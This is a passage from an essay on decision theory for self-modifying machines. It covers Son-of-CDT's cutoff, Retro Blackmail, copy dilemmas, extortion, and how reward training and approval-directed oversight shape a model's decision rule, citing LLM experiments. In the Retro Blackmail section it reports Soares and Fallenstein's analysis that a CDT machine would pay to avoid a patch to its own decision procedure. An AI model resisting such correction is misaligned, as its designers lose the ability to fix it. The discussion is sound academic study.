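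Strictly, the definition should concern the predictor's action, because the machine gains nothing from changing the predictor's opinion if the contents of the boxes stay the same. Even a real effect on that action is not worth the $1,000 that one-boxing costs if it is smaller than one chance in a thousand.

### Programs that cannot tell which predictor they face

A machine facing two boxes may not know when the predictor got his information. The designer's condition for installing one-boxing in such a machine was that *s*(2*r* − 1) exceeds 0.001, where *s* is the probability that the predictor read the new code and *r* is his accuracy when he does. This follows from the threshold for δ. If he read the new code, installing the one-box program instead of the two-box program raises the probability of a full box from 1 − *r* to *r*. If he used only old information, the choice of program doesn't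 change that probability. Averaged over these two cases, δ is *s*(2*r* − 1), whatever the old information suggested.

The derivation requires that the designer's choice of program doesn't affect whether the predictor reads it. If the predictor reads only programs with a reputation for one-boxing, the designer has to use a different *s* for each program.

With a perfect predictor, *r* = 1 and *s* only has to exceed 0.1%. The threshold is higher for less accurate predictors, rising to 0.2% at 75% accuracy, 1% at 55%, and 10% at 50.5%. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* describes a predictor of the mixed kind, who tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the box at random or to find out what the agent would do and act on that. Overall, he is right 75% of the time. If his method responds to the installed program, one-boxing is worth $750,000 to the designer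 and two-boxing $251,000. Here *s* is one half and *r* is 1, so δ is one half, which gives the same difference of $499,000.

For most mixtures, then, a machine that cannot tell the cases apart should take one box. An exception for predictors with old information is useful only if the machine can recognise them. Each time it correctly identifies such a predictor and also takes the second box, it gains $1,000.

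The machine has to recognise them very reliably, though. If it wrongly concludes that a predictor used old information, it will take both boxes from someone who read the new code and probably foresaw the mistake. With a 99% accurate predictor, this costs the machine $979,000 on average. The exception loses money unless the machine makes fewer than one such mistake for every 979 predictors it correctly identifies as using old information. A careful designer would have the machine take one box whenever the evidence is doubtful.

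### Whether the exception is worth writing

Arbital summarises Son-of-CDT as LDT about correlations formed after 7am and CDT about correlations formed before. There is reason to doubt that a CDT agent would write the second half. At 7am it is choosing between a program that always takes one box and a program that takes one box unless the predictor used information from before 7am, in which case it takes both. A good predictor who scanned the agent at 6:59 will know which program it is about to install. If it installs the first, he will have expected one-boxing and put the million in the box. If it installs the second, he will have expected two-boxing and left the box empty, so making this exception seems to cost the agent the million.

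If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the figures behind this objection are $990,000 without the exception and $11,000 with it. They are correct as conditional expectations, and an onlooker who learned which program the agent had installed would be right to use them to estimate its winnings. But these figures don't apply under CDT, because installing a program at 7am does not change what the predictor saw at 6:59. Under CDT, the values are 1,000,000*q* without the exception and 1,000,000*q* + 1,000 with it.

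Adding the exception is still worth $1,000 more than leaving it out, even if the predictor has already foreseen a program without it and *q* is 0.99, so the agent adds it. A CDT agent that leaves it out because of what the predictor "must have known" is treating the addition as evidence about an earlier scan. If it had reasoned that way at the boxes, it would have taken one box without needing to rewrite itself.

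A related proposal is that CDT would hand control to an agent that follows LDT without any exception. Suppose a machine cares only about making as many paperclips as possible and can appoint any successor with the same goal. LDT agents get more out of predictors of every kind, including those with old information, so an LDT successor will end up with more resources and make more paperclips. The machine should therefore appoint one. To check this, suppose the successor will meet one predictor who reads its code after 7am and is right 99% of the time, and another who relies on a scan from 6am:

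| Successor | Predictor with the new code | Predictor with the 6am scan |
|---|---|---|
| Continues with CDT | $11,000 | $1,000,000*q* + $1,000 |
| LDT with the exception | $990,000 | $1,000,000*q* + $1,000 |
| LDT without the exception | $990,000 | $1,000,000*q* |

By causal standards, the LDT successor is $978,000 better than one that continues with CDT, and $1,000 worse than the successor with the exception. The proposal ranks them differently because it assigns a higher *q* to the LDT successor. That would be legitimate if appointing a successor made the predictor look again and update his forecast. But then his information would come from after 7am, his prediction would fall after the cutoff, and both LDT successors would take one box from him. So whether his information comes from before or after 7am, the machine would never prefer to omit the exception to get the million.

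There is also a more general reason why a CDT agent cannot prefer the successor without the exception when both are available at no cost. CDT treats appointing a successor like any other act, even when it happens inside the agent's own hardware. According to CDT, an agent at the boxes has no reason to take one box itself, so it also has no reason to appoint a successor who would immediately do so.

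The doubters are right when the choice of programs is narrower. A programmer may have working code for LDT but be unable to add the exception reliably. If her only alternative is to keep CDT, she should install LDT as long as the machine will meet at least one predictor who reads its new code for every 979 who use old information. She should also leave the exception out if writing it costs more than the extra thousands it will earn. The disagreement is partly about how much control the old program has over the new one. If the old program can settle every later choice in advance, CDT makes those choices one by one and arrives at the exception, but if it can only pick a general method from a short list, it may well pick plain LDT.

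### Why later machines keep the same cutoff

Son-of-CDT may write code for other machines or rewrite itself. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, all the resulting agents keep the same cutoff, which is the time when the original CDT agent first wrote code. Each agent checks whether the predictor's knowledge of it is causally downstream of that time.

At 7am, a CDT agent will install a program whose successors keep 7am as their cutoff. Suppose the program will build a new machine at noon. A predictor scans the program at 10am, infers what the noon machine will do, and fills the boxes at 1pm. If the noon machine used its own construction time as the cutoff, it would treat the 10am scan as already settled and take both boxes, and the predictor would foresee this. At 7am, though, the agent can still influence the scan, because the predictor will read the construction plans. If the predictor is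 99% accurate, a program that builds a one-boxing machine at noon has an expected payoff of $990,000, while a program that lets the cutoff move to noon has an expected payoff of $11,000.

Son-of-CDT also has no reason to move the cutoff earlier. A machine built at noon to follow LDT without exception would take one box even from a predictor who relies on a 6am scan. Son-of-CDT treats that scan as beyond its influence, as the CDT agent did at 7am, so by that standard the change would lose $1,000 per encounter and gain nothing. Each generation therefore passes the exception on to the next.

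An agent that continues to follow CDT has no such fixed point. Arbital describes one that, before the predictor arrives, pays $100 to have an assistant threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the thousand dollars behind. After the predictor has visited, the agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away, even if it believes that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty.

Son-of-CDT's descendants, by contrast, have to keep a record of when the original CDT agent rewrote itself, although most of them did not exist then. Suppose one family of machines descends from a CDT agent that rewrote itself at 7am, and another from an identical agent that did so at 8am. Years later, a machine from each family faces boxes that a predictor filled based on a 7:30am scan of that machine's ancestor. The machine from the 7am family takes one box and the machine from the 8am family takes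 both, although they may be equally capable, have the same goals, and differ only in when their ancestors rewrote themselves.

### Recognising a machine that CDT designed

Descent raises a further problem if other agents try to take it into account. A negotiator might plan to demand nearly all the gains from every deal with a machine designed by a causal decision theorist, and to offer other machines fair terms. He then has to define which machines count as designed by a causal decision theorist, and a definition that serves his purpose is hard to find.

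A causal decision theorist could count every agent that came into existence after the first CDT agent as a product of CDT. But some people have already followed CDT, so this would include every machine that anyone builds from now on. He could count only agents whose goals resemble those of an earlier CDT agent, but those people had ordinary human goals, so every machine with humanlike goals would count. Or he could count only agents that a CDT agent made on purpose, together with whatever those agents made on purpose. Then an LDT machine would count if one of its engineers had once followed CDT, or had a parent who followed it and planned to have children.

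The natural reply is that ancestry is the wrong criterion. Son-of-CDT is a particular way of making decisions, as well defined as CDT, and CDT agents with the power to install anything should converge on it. The negotiator could recognise it by reading a machine's code and finding that the machine treats predictions differently depending on whether they rest on information from before a certain date.

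This works only if CDT agents do converge, and what they would build depends on which agents they expect their machines to meet. Arbital describes a being called Upsilon, who puts the million in the opaque box only for agents that take one box because that option comes first alphabetically. Arbital uses this as an example of an unfair test, since Upsilon rewards how an agent chooses rather than what it chooses. A CDT designer has no reason to care whether the test is fair. If she expects her machine to face only Upsilon, and he will read the code after she installs it, she will install a program that chooses alphabetically. The best program is "LDT after the cutoff and CDT before it" only where other agents respond to what a machine would do and ignore how it decides.

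Son-of-CDT is better understood as the solution to a designer's problem than as one fixed piece of code, and different designers may get different solutions. To apply the cutoff, a machine needs the date of the first installation and some idea of where the other party got his information. Nobody has to trace the machine's ancestry. If the negotiator would offer better terms to a machine with different code, his policy falls after the cutoff, and the designer can choose the code with him in mind. If he looks only at who built the machine, no choice of program will change his offer.

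## What the cutoff costs: predictors with old code and designers who think alike

Son-of-CDT does well against anyone who reads its code after it is installed. But if someone predicts its behavior from older information, it treats the prediction as settled, just as CDT would, and can lose heavily as a result. Soares and Fallenstein constructed a case called *Retro Blackmail* to show how large the losses can be.

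### Retro Blackmail

The rich machine and the honest researcher from Counterfactual Blackmail return, but now the researcher has an old version of the machine's code. Events happen in this order:

1. The researcher gets a copy of the machine's original source code, which follows CDT.
2. The machine has an opportunity to rewrite its program.
3. The researcher decides whether to release a virus that will cost him and the machine $150 million each.
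4. If he releases it, the machine can pay him $100 million to deactivate it.

Both of them know all this. As before, the researcher releases the virus only if he is confident that the machine will pay. To predict whether it will, he has to infer from the original code how the machine will rewrite itself and what the resulting program will do.

If the original code would lead the machine to turn itself into a refuser, the researcher could deduce this and would keep the virus to himself. Soares and Fallenstein think that the machine should clearly use its opportunity in this way. CDT recommends against it, for a reason that the causal graph makes visible:

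```
original code ---> researcher's forecast ---> virus ---------> loss
      |                                                         ^
      +---> rewriting ---> new program ---> response to virus --+
```

Intervening on the rewriting deletes the arrow from the original code to the rewriting, and no other path connects the rewriting to the forecast. Let *p* be the machine's probability that the researcher will release the virus. The machine expects to lose 150*p* million dollars if it installs a refusing program and 100*p* million if it stays willing to pay. By causal standards, the change raises its expected loss by 50*p* million dollars without making the release less likely.

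The machine would decline the patch even if the offer came before the researcher had any code, provided he was going to get the original version.

A CDT machine that is certain of being blackmailed has *p* = 1, so it would give up anything less than $50 million to avoid the patch. Soares and Fallenstein put the figure at $49 million. It would then pay the researcher his $100 million, losing $149 million in total, which it considers $1 million better than being patched. A machine whose original code led it to accept the patch would have lost nothing.

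The $49 million figure depends on how one draws the causal graph. The researcher bases the forecast on a model of the machine, in effect a copy, and *p* is the probability that this copy declines the patch. If the graph leaves the copy's choice open and the machine sets *p* at 50%, the machine would pay at most $25 million. If the graph instead shows the original code as a common cause, and the machine knows that code, the result changes. The machine prefers to decline for any *p* above zero, so it should expect a copy with the same code to decline too, which raises *p* to 1.

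Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT machine would resist some attempts to improve its decision procedure. Even by their standards, such resistance is not always a mistake, because the patch protects the machine only if the researcher can foresee it. Suppose engineers force the patch on the machine in a way nobody could have predicted from the original code. The researcher still expects payment and releases the virus, and the patched machine loses $150 million instead of the $100 million an unpatched one would have lost. Soares and Fallenstein agree that in a similar case, where a programmer can alter one of two copies before a prisoner's dilemma, the programmer should make that copy defect.

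### Does the copy decide independently?

Soares and Fallenstein write out the CDT machine's reasoning as a monologue. The researcher will act on what the copy would do, the machine reasons, and nothing it does now controls the copy. Its losses are then:

| | Copy accepts the patch | Copy declines the patch |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine accepts** | $0 | $150 million |
| **Machine declines** | $0 | $100 million |

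The machine declines. If the copy accepts, the researcher never attacks, so the machine's choice makes no difference. If the copy declines, the researcher will attack, and the machine is better off being able to pay.

They would like a decision theory to support the machine in reasoning that the copy is considering the same question with the same code and will reach the same conclusion. That leaves only two possible outcomes in the table. If both accept, the machine loses nothing, and if both decline, it loses $100 million, so it accepts.

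The two monologues differ over one premise, that the copy's choices "are independent of my own". The CDT machine may be certain that the copy will make the same choice, as the $49 million figure assumes, but it denies that accepting the patch would make the copy accept. So when it considers what would happen if it accepted, it holds the copy's choice fixed. In the rival reasoning, both choices change together because they are outputs of one algorithm.

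This disagreement can matter even if the copy is inexact. A researcher with the original code may not know what the machine has learned since, which could affect its decision. Suppose he predicts the decision correctly with probability *m* and attacks whenever he expects to be paid. If the machine reasons as though his forecast depended on its choice, it compares an expected loss of 150(1 − *m*) million for refusing to pay with 100*m* million for paying. It refuses if *m* exceeds 60%.

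Policy selection does not remove the disagreement. An agent using a variant of CDT that chooses among policies refuses to pay in Counterfactual Blackmail, but Soares and Fallenstein point out that it still pays in Retro Blackmail. Neither a policy nor an act chosen now can influence the researcher's copy.

Another possible repair is to move the cutoff back, so that the machine does whatever CDT would have recommended committing to before its original code existed. This works in Retro Blackmail because whoever chooses the original code also determines what the researcher will read. A CDT machine would not adopt this rule by itself, since by its own standards it would only lose money by doing so, but a programmer could write the rule into the first version.

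The repair works only if some earlier choice would have shaped both the machine and the forecast, and there may be no such choice. Critics imagine two civilisations so far apart that no signal has ever passed between them. Each builds a machine, and the machines spread outwards, meet and play a prisoner's dilemma. Their programs may be alike, but neither civilisation could have influenced the other's program before the machines met.

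### Two designers, one prisoner's dilemma

The same difficulty arises between two programmers in neighbouring towns. The following case is derived from the causal formula, not taken from the literature.

Ada and Boris are causal decision theorists who have the same information and reason the same way, and each knows this about the other. Each programs a machine to play one round of the earlier prisoner's dilemma against the other's machine. As before, each gets 2 if both machines cooperate and 1 if both defect. Ada and Boris can't communicate, and neither machine can inspect the other.

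Ada can install a program that cooperates with any probability *c* she likes. Let *p* be her probability that Boris's machine will cooperate. Nothing she installs affects his program, so *p* is the same for every *c*. As before, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1, so her expected payoff is

*c* × 2*p* + (1 − *c*) × (2*p* + 1) = 2*p* + 1 − *c*

This is highest when *c* = 0, so she writes a program that always defects. Boris does the same calculation and writes the same program, so each gets 1.

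When a machine chose its program before being copied, the expected payoff was 1 + *c*, and cooperation was best because one installation determined how both players would behave. Ada's installation determines only how her own machine behaves. She may be sure that Boris is writing the same program, but this gives her no causal reason to cooperate. Installing hers first doesn't help either, because she still can't influence his choice if he hasn't seen her program.

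The two programs are correlated because of how Ada and Boris learned to reason, long before either wrote any code. A commenter on the essay *Can you control the past* says the general problem with Son-of-CDT is that it "continues to neglect correlations that existed prior to self-modification".

The result changes if the machines can read each other's code before they play. Ada still has no influence over what Boris writes, but she can now influence what his machine does when it reads her program. Consider a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it, character for character, and otherwise defects. Suppose Ada thinks that Boris has installed this matching program with probability *w*, and that otherwise his machine always defects:

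| Ada installs | Boris has the matching program | Boris's machine always defects | Ada's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching program | 2 | 1 | 1 + *w* |
| Program that always defects | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The matching program is better if there is any chance that Boris has installed it too. If both designers choose it, they cooperate through causal reasoning alone, and each gets 2. If each is certain that the other will install a defector, the two programs are worth the same to them, so mutual defection is still possible.

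Designers who think alike could well write programs that differ in a comment or a variable name, and then the matching program would defect. LaVictoire and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, studied a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between algorithms that can read each other's source code. Earlier methods of reaching cooperation required the programs to be identical or nearly so, but the paper describes a natural class of programs that cooperate without this prior coordination. Their cooperation is also a Nash equilibrium, so neither side could do better by changing only its own program. Causal designers need this property because Ada evaluates every change to her program while holding Boris's program fixed.

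### Threats aimed at CDT's descendants

Critics in online discussions of decision theory have argued that the cutoff encourages extortion. Another agent, perhaps built earlier or far away, could rewrite itself to start a mutually destructive war with any machine descended from a CDT designer unless that machine hands over 99% of its resources. When the two meet, the extortionist proves that it runs this code. The machine treats the threat as something its own installation could not have influenced, so it complies.

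The critics also describe a milder version based on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Suppose the responder has configured itself to reject any offer below $9.99. A causal designer who believes that nothing she installs will change this will build a proposer that offers $9.99 and keeps a cent.

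One reply is that an extortionist can single out any design. It could threaten machines that follow LDT, machines built by a particular engineer, or machines based on ideas from a particular website. If it can prove the threat is real, and war would be worse than paying, we would hope those machines pay too. It is then unclear why CDT's descendants should be especially vulnerable.

The critics answer that a sensible extortionist first works out whether a threat is worth preparing. Suppose it would gain 99 units if the machine pays and lose 100 in a war. The threat is then worth preparing only if the probability of payment is more than 100/199, or just over half. The extortionist can count on payment from a CDT-descended machine. An LDT machine would take into account that the extortionist is forecasting its answer, and it might refuse for that reason, though the critics can't be certain because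 nobody has fully specified LDT.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on the extortionist. If the extortionist would threaten a design no matter how that design responded, refusing gains nothing, and every machine that prefers 1% of its resources to ruin should pay. If it threatens only machines that it expects to pay, a reputation for refusing is valuable. Son-of-CDT benefits from such a reputation too, as long as the extortionist bases its forecast on the installed program. It is especially vulnerable to extortionists that threaten only machines they expect to pay and that base this expectation on information from before the cutoff.

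Such an extortionist also has to prove what code it is running. It might load its program inside secure hardware that its target supplies and trusts. But then the target knows in advance that a threat may be coming, and can install a program that refuses threats before it hands over the hardware. The critics suggest that a powerful enough machine wouldn't need the hardware, because it could deduce the laws of physics and the starting conditions of the universe and simulate everything up to the extortionist's creation. Sceptics object that quantum events are random, and that simulating the whole universe would not tell the machine where in the universe it is. Without a method like these, the extortionist has to make its threat through ordinary contact, which may give the target time to respond.

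A designer can also make her machine harder to single out by concealing its history. If the extortionist cannot tell a CDT-descended machine from one that has always followed LDT, it has to threaten both or neither. CDT can recommend concealment because it causally affects what others later learn about the machine.

### Who would have the old code

Soares and Fallenstein warn that anyone with a machine's original source code could put it into a Newcomb-like situation that began in its past. The machine's programmers are the most likely people to have that code. In one example, a machine faces a prisoner's dilemma with its programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If they base their prediction on the version they wrote, nothing the machine later installs will affect the prediction, so Son-of-CDT defects.

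A human designer can avoid much of this exposure. The machine in Retro Blackmail starts out with CDT and can change only later. If a causal decision theorist writes a refusing program as the first version, a researcher who steals the original code will find that the machine refuses. Only someone who had predicted the designer herself, before she wrote anything, could exploit the machine. Models of people are usually less accurate than copies of source code, although a designer who has published her views on decision theory may be easy to predict.

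A machine that already runs CDT can rewrite itself and try to make its new program known. Suppose it is certain to be blackmailed if it does nothing. It could instead rewrite itself to refuse and send the researcher proof, which has probability *k* of reaching and convincing him before he acts. Its expected loss is then 150(1 − *k*) million dollars, compared with 100 million if it does nothing, so CDT recommends the rewrite if *k* exceeds one third. The researcher's caution helps the machine, because he will not release the virus unless he is confident of payment. But he can protect his position by making it known that he ignores all messages. Rewriting itself is then pointless for the machine according to CDT, which he can also foresee.

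Uncertainty about which version of the code the researcher has read can also protect the machine. Suppose the machine will face many blackmailers, cannot tell which version each has read, and must respond to all of them the same way. If a fraction *s* of them read the new code accurately and the rest are certain to attack, a refusing program loses an average of 150(1 − *s*) million dollars per blackmailer, and a paying program loses 100 million. Refusing is better if *s* exceeds one third. Blackmailers with the old code who can follow this calculation will then expect a refusal and leave the machine alone. To get paid, a blackmailer would have to convince the machine that he had seen only the old code.

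The remaining losses come from predictors who rely on old information, are known to do so, and cannot be reached. A causal decision theorist accepts these losses, arguing that installing new code cannot change what was already fixed. The researcher has the original code and will draw the same conclusion from it whatever the machine does next. Machines that escape blackmail had different original code, but a machine deciding whether to accept a patch cannot choose to have had different code.

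The critics judge the machine by how it fares overall. Schwarz describes this as the intuition behind Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, which measures the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. By that measure, accepting the patch is better by $100 million. A causal decision theorist agrees with this figure. Before anyone wrote the original code, she would have paid up to $100 million to have it written differently. But once the researcher has his copy and is certain to attack, she would pay up to $50 million to stop anyone from changing the program.

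## Changing the machine's goals or its reward instead of its decision rule

Son-of-CDT has the same goals as the CDT machine it replaces but a different decision rule. A designer could instead keep CDT and change the machine's goals, or train the machine with rewards and let the training determine its decision rule. Both are choices about how to design the machine, so a causal decision theorist compares them with Son-of-CDT by their expected effects.

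### A machine that cares about its copy

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz grants that selfish CDT agents can do badly against blackmailers and copies, and that situations with a similar structure arguably come up a lot. But he argues that evolution need not have favoured a different decision rule, because changing the agent's utilities can produce the same behaviour. To design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent "who cares what happens to others".

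Suppose the machine in the earlier copy dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection 1, adds *w* times its copy's payoff to its own:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 + 2*w* | 3*w* |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 + *w* |

Cooperating is better in the left column if 2 + 2*w* exceeds 3, and in the right column if 3*w* exceeds 1 + *w*. Both conditions simplify to *w* > 1/2. In either column, cooperating lowers the machine's own payoff by 1 and raises the copy's by 2, so the machine cooperates once it values the copy's payoff at more than half its own. The advantage of cooperating is 2*w* − 1 however likely the copy is to cooperate. The machine needs no view about whether the copy reasons the same way, because the dominance reasoning that used to favour defection now favours cooperation.

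The threshold depends on the payoffs. In Schwarz's version, two prisoners get one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the other gets ten. He says that silence becomes dominant for a prisoner who cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own. Strictly, it is only weakly dominant, because if the clone confesses, the sentences add up to ten years whatever she does. If she cares half as much about the clone as about herself, she should stay silent only if she thinks the clone is more than about 42% likely to stay silent. If two such prisoners are each sure that the other will confess, both will confess.

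### Pride and blackmail

Schwarz proposes protecting an agent from blackmail by giving it a vengeful streak, or enough pride that it would rather suffer than submit. In Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail cases, the researcher demands $100 million and his virus would cost the machine $150 million. Suppose the machine values refusing at $60 million. Once the virus is released, the machine counts a loss of $90 million if it refuses and $100 million if it pays, so CDT recommends refusing. Any value above $50 million would lead to the same recommendation. A researcher who foresees the refusal won't release the virus.

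Pride also works in Retro Blackmail if it was part of the original code. The machine has no reason to remove its pride when it gets the chance to rewrite itself, because paying is the worse outcome by its present goals. The researcher can work this out from the old code. A selfish CDT machine would not give itself pride after the researcher had copied its code, for the same reason that it would decline a patch that made it refuse to pay.

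However, a fixed amount of pride only reduces how much the researcher can extract. The machine in this example pays any demand below $90 million, so a researcher who knows the figure can ask for $89 million. To refuse every demand, the machine must value refusing at $150 million or more, and then it would rather suffer the damage than pay $1. Schwarz thinks that someone facing ruin should obviously pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid it, if the situation will never recur. He can still approve of the proud machine's refusal, because the machine has different goals. But a designer who counts only dollars loses $150 million if the researcher attacks anyway.

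A machine that cares about others is easier to blackmail. Suppose it gives the researcher's gains and losses a weight of 0.6. Paying him counts as a loss of only $40 million, because he gains what the machine hands over. Refusing counts as a loss of $240 million, because the virus hurts him too. The machine would pay anything up to $600 million. The designer therefore has to make it care about its copies but not its blackmailers, which requires specifying how it tells them apart.

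### What altered goals leave out, and what they cost

Schwarz concedes that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, whether the large box is opaque or transparent. Lewis treated the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, but the two differ for this design because cooperating gives the copy something the machine can value, while leaving $1,000 in the transparent box helps nobody. A designer could give the machine an aversion to taking that box that outweighs the $1,000, and CDT would then recommend taking only the other one. Schwarz does not propose this, because he thinks that Newcomb's problem "practically never arises in worlds like ours".

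The choice between decision theories is more likely to matter for software than for people. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, says that it probably makes no difference in most situations. But he adds that Newcomb's problem and the copy dilemma are both easy to set up for agents whose source code can be copied, and that successful software normally exists in many copies. Changing the agent's goals can deal with the copy dilemma, but not with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor reads the agent's code before filling the boxes.

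The changed goals also affect the machine's behaviour when nobody is predicting it. With *w* = 0.6, it gives up a dollar whenever somebody else would gain more than $1.67. It cooperates even with an unrelated program that is certain to defect, and gets 0 instead of 1. A machine that values refusing demands at $60 million may turn down a sensible legal settlement because it looks like a demand. If the designer shares these goals, she loses nothing by them. If she wants only money, they keep losing her money. Son-of-CDT avoids these losses because it departs from CDT only where doing so benefits her.

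Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, measured what such goals gain and lose. They trained small language models on a game called *Trust-and-Split*, in which two players exchange messages and divide coins over several rounds. In each round the coins are worth ten times as much to one player as to the other. Some models learned from their own reward alone, and others from the sum of both players' rewards, which amounts to *w* = 1. A third group learned by *Advantage Alignment*, a method that encourages a model to help an opponent when play has been going well for it and to retaliate when it has not. Average rewards per round were:

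| Trained on | Against its own kind | Against a model trained on its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

Suppose a designer releases many copies of one model, and a fraction *f* of the model's games are against other copies, while the rest are against models trained on their own reward. On these figures, training on the sum beats training on own reward if *f* exceeds about 31%. Advantage Alignment beats training on own reward if *f* exceeds only about 8%, and it beats training on the sum until *f* reaches about 51%. But it depends on being able to retaliate in later rounds, so it doesn't help in a dilemma that the machine plays once. Two of the eight training runs also ended in greedy play.

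### Scoring the act or its outcome

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Oesterheld studies a simplified case, the *approval-directed agent*, which chooses whatever act it expects to earn the highest score from an overseer. The overseer, who may be a person or a program, scores the act by how much utility she expects it to have produced. She may calculate the score with a different decision theory from the one the machine uses to maximise it.

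If the overseer of a machine in Newcomb's problem sees how much money it took home, knowing how many boxes it took adds nothing to her estimate of its winnings. The causal and evidential formulas therefore both give the actual winnings as the score. The machine then uses its own decision theory to maximise its winnings, so a CDT machine takes both boxes and an EDT machine takes one.

Now suppose the money goes into an investment that the overseer cannot inspect, and she sees only how many boxes the machine took. If the predictor is 99% accurate, an evidential overseer scores one-boxing at 990,000 and two-boxing at 11,000. The machine's act causes this score, so even a CDT machine takes one box. A causal overseer scores two-boxing 1,000 higher than one-boxing, so even an EDT machine takes both.

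| | Evidential overseer | Causal overseer |
|---|---|---|
| CDT machine, overseer sees the winnings | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| EDT machine, overseer sees the winnings | One box | One box |
| Either machine, overseer sees only the act | One box | Both boxes |

A causal overseer who sees only that the machine took both boxes will believe that it probably won only $1,000, because causal and evidential decision theorists agree about what to believe after an act. But if her scores reflect this belief, the machine will learn to take one box, which she considers the wrong choice. To train it to take both, she must give scores that she considers inaccurate. Oesterheld suggests that she would rather have the right choice, and would therefore score by the causal formula.

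A designer who sets up the scoring before the predictor reads the machine avoids this conflict. She has causal reasons to want the machine to take one box from this predictor, and the evidential scores match the values she gave the two programs when she compared them, so accurate scores produce the machine she wants. The conflict returns only for predictors whose information dates from before the cutoff. She would have to score those cases by the causal formula to train Son-of-CDT's exception into the machine.

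An overseer who scores single acts does not produce a machine that refuses blackmail. Oesterheld assumes that the overseer knows everything the machine knows, including that the virus is out, so she scores paying higher than refusing under either formula. His model also allows the "act" to be a whole policy, and an evidential overseer who scored policies without assuming that the virus was out would reward refusal.

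If a designer wants the overseer's decision theory to determine the machine's choices, Oesterheld advises having the overseer give scores before she observes the world again. Those scores are less accurate, so the machine may learn more slowly. If the overseer looks at both the act and the world, she and the machine need to follow the same theory. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* gives another reason to prefer approval. An overseer who judges acts carelessly will probably get a half-hearted machine, whereas a badly specified goal can produce one that works against its users.

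### What ordinary training produces

Oesterheld left open which decision theory trained machines follow. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) partly answered this question in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. They proved that an algorithm that learns a value for each act can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one that chooses only acts that are best given that the agent follows that policy. One-boxing is not ratifiable, because even a reliable one-boxer would win more by taking both boxes.

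Even a design that looks evidential can end up two-boxing. A designer might train a model to predict the reward from each act, and have the machine choose the act with the highest predicted reward. The predictions are unreliable for acts the machine never tries, so designers usually have it act partly at random during training. A discussion of *Language models can be utility maximising agents* points out that in Newcomb-like problems this tends to produce behaviour like CDT's. A random choice made after the predictor's forecast is no evidence about that forecast, so two-boxing earns more reward in the training data.

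*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) tested this on the copy dilemma with Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers mostly used the earlier payoffs minus 1. They drew 16 answers to each prompt, scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If nine-tenths of the answers cooperate, a cooperator averages about 0.8 and a defector about 1.8, so training favours defection. But the group's average payoff falls from 0.9 at that point to 0 once every answer defects.

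After 70 steps of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On a benchmark of 130 questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. The researchers built the environment to make the effect easy to observe, and they cannot estimate its size in commercial training.

A model's stated opinion may be a poor guide to its behaviour, so a designer should test what her machine does. Mallen, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also argues that training reinforces defection, but notes that a model seeking reward might endorse EDT in a philosophical discussion if it expected to be rewarded for it.

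This training gives a causal designer the wrong result. Like the machine that could rewrite itself before someone copied it, she is choosing the program that both players will run, so under CDT she should install cooperation. But the training evaluates each answer while holding the other answers fixed, as a CDT machine does after someone has copied it.

Participants in the discussion of the Kimi experiment suggested two alternatives. A designer could reward the copies for their combined payoff, which again sets *w* to 1. Or she could create many variants of the model, have each play against exact copies of itself, and keep those that score best. This favours full cooperation, for the same reason that CDT recommends installing a cooperating program before the copying.

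Neither method is likely to teach the model the cutoff. One participant thought commercial incentives would all be consistent with machines that act like Son-of-CDT. Another replied that training against defection would more probably push models towards EDT or a form of LDT, the main theories the models have already learned that support cooperating with a copy. The resulting machine would then lack Son-of-CDT's exception for old predictions.

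A designer who builds on an existing model also inherits its habits. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine language models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated from somewhere between 60% and 80% upward. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, tending to reason that it had no control over the other player. Some models responded to similarity scores that were random noise, so a designer who relies on this kind of cooperation has to make sure that opponents cannot simply claim to be similar.

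The table compares the designs when each machine keeps its program. The altered goals are to give a copy's payoff a weight above 1/2 and to value pride at more than $50 million. The blackmailer demands $100 million after releasing the virus.

| Design | Newcomb's problem | Copy dilemma | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with selfish goals | Both boxes | Defects | Pays |
| Son-of-CDT | One box if the prediction falls after the cutoff, otherwise both | Cooperates with copies made after the installation | Refuses if the forecast falls after the cutoff, otherwise pays |
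| CDT with altered goals | Both boxes | Cooperates | Refuses |
| Evidential overseer who sees only the act | One box | Cooperates | Pays, unless she scores whole policies |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on its own payoff | Both boxes | Defects | Pays, if training includes attacks |

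## Spohn's argument that causal decision theorists should take one box

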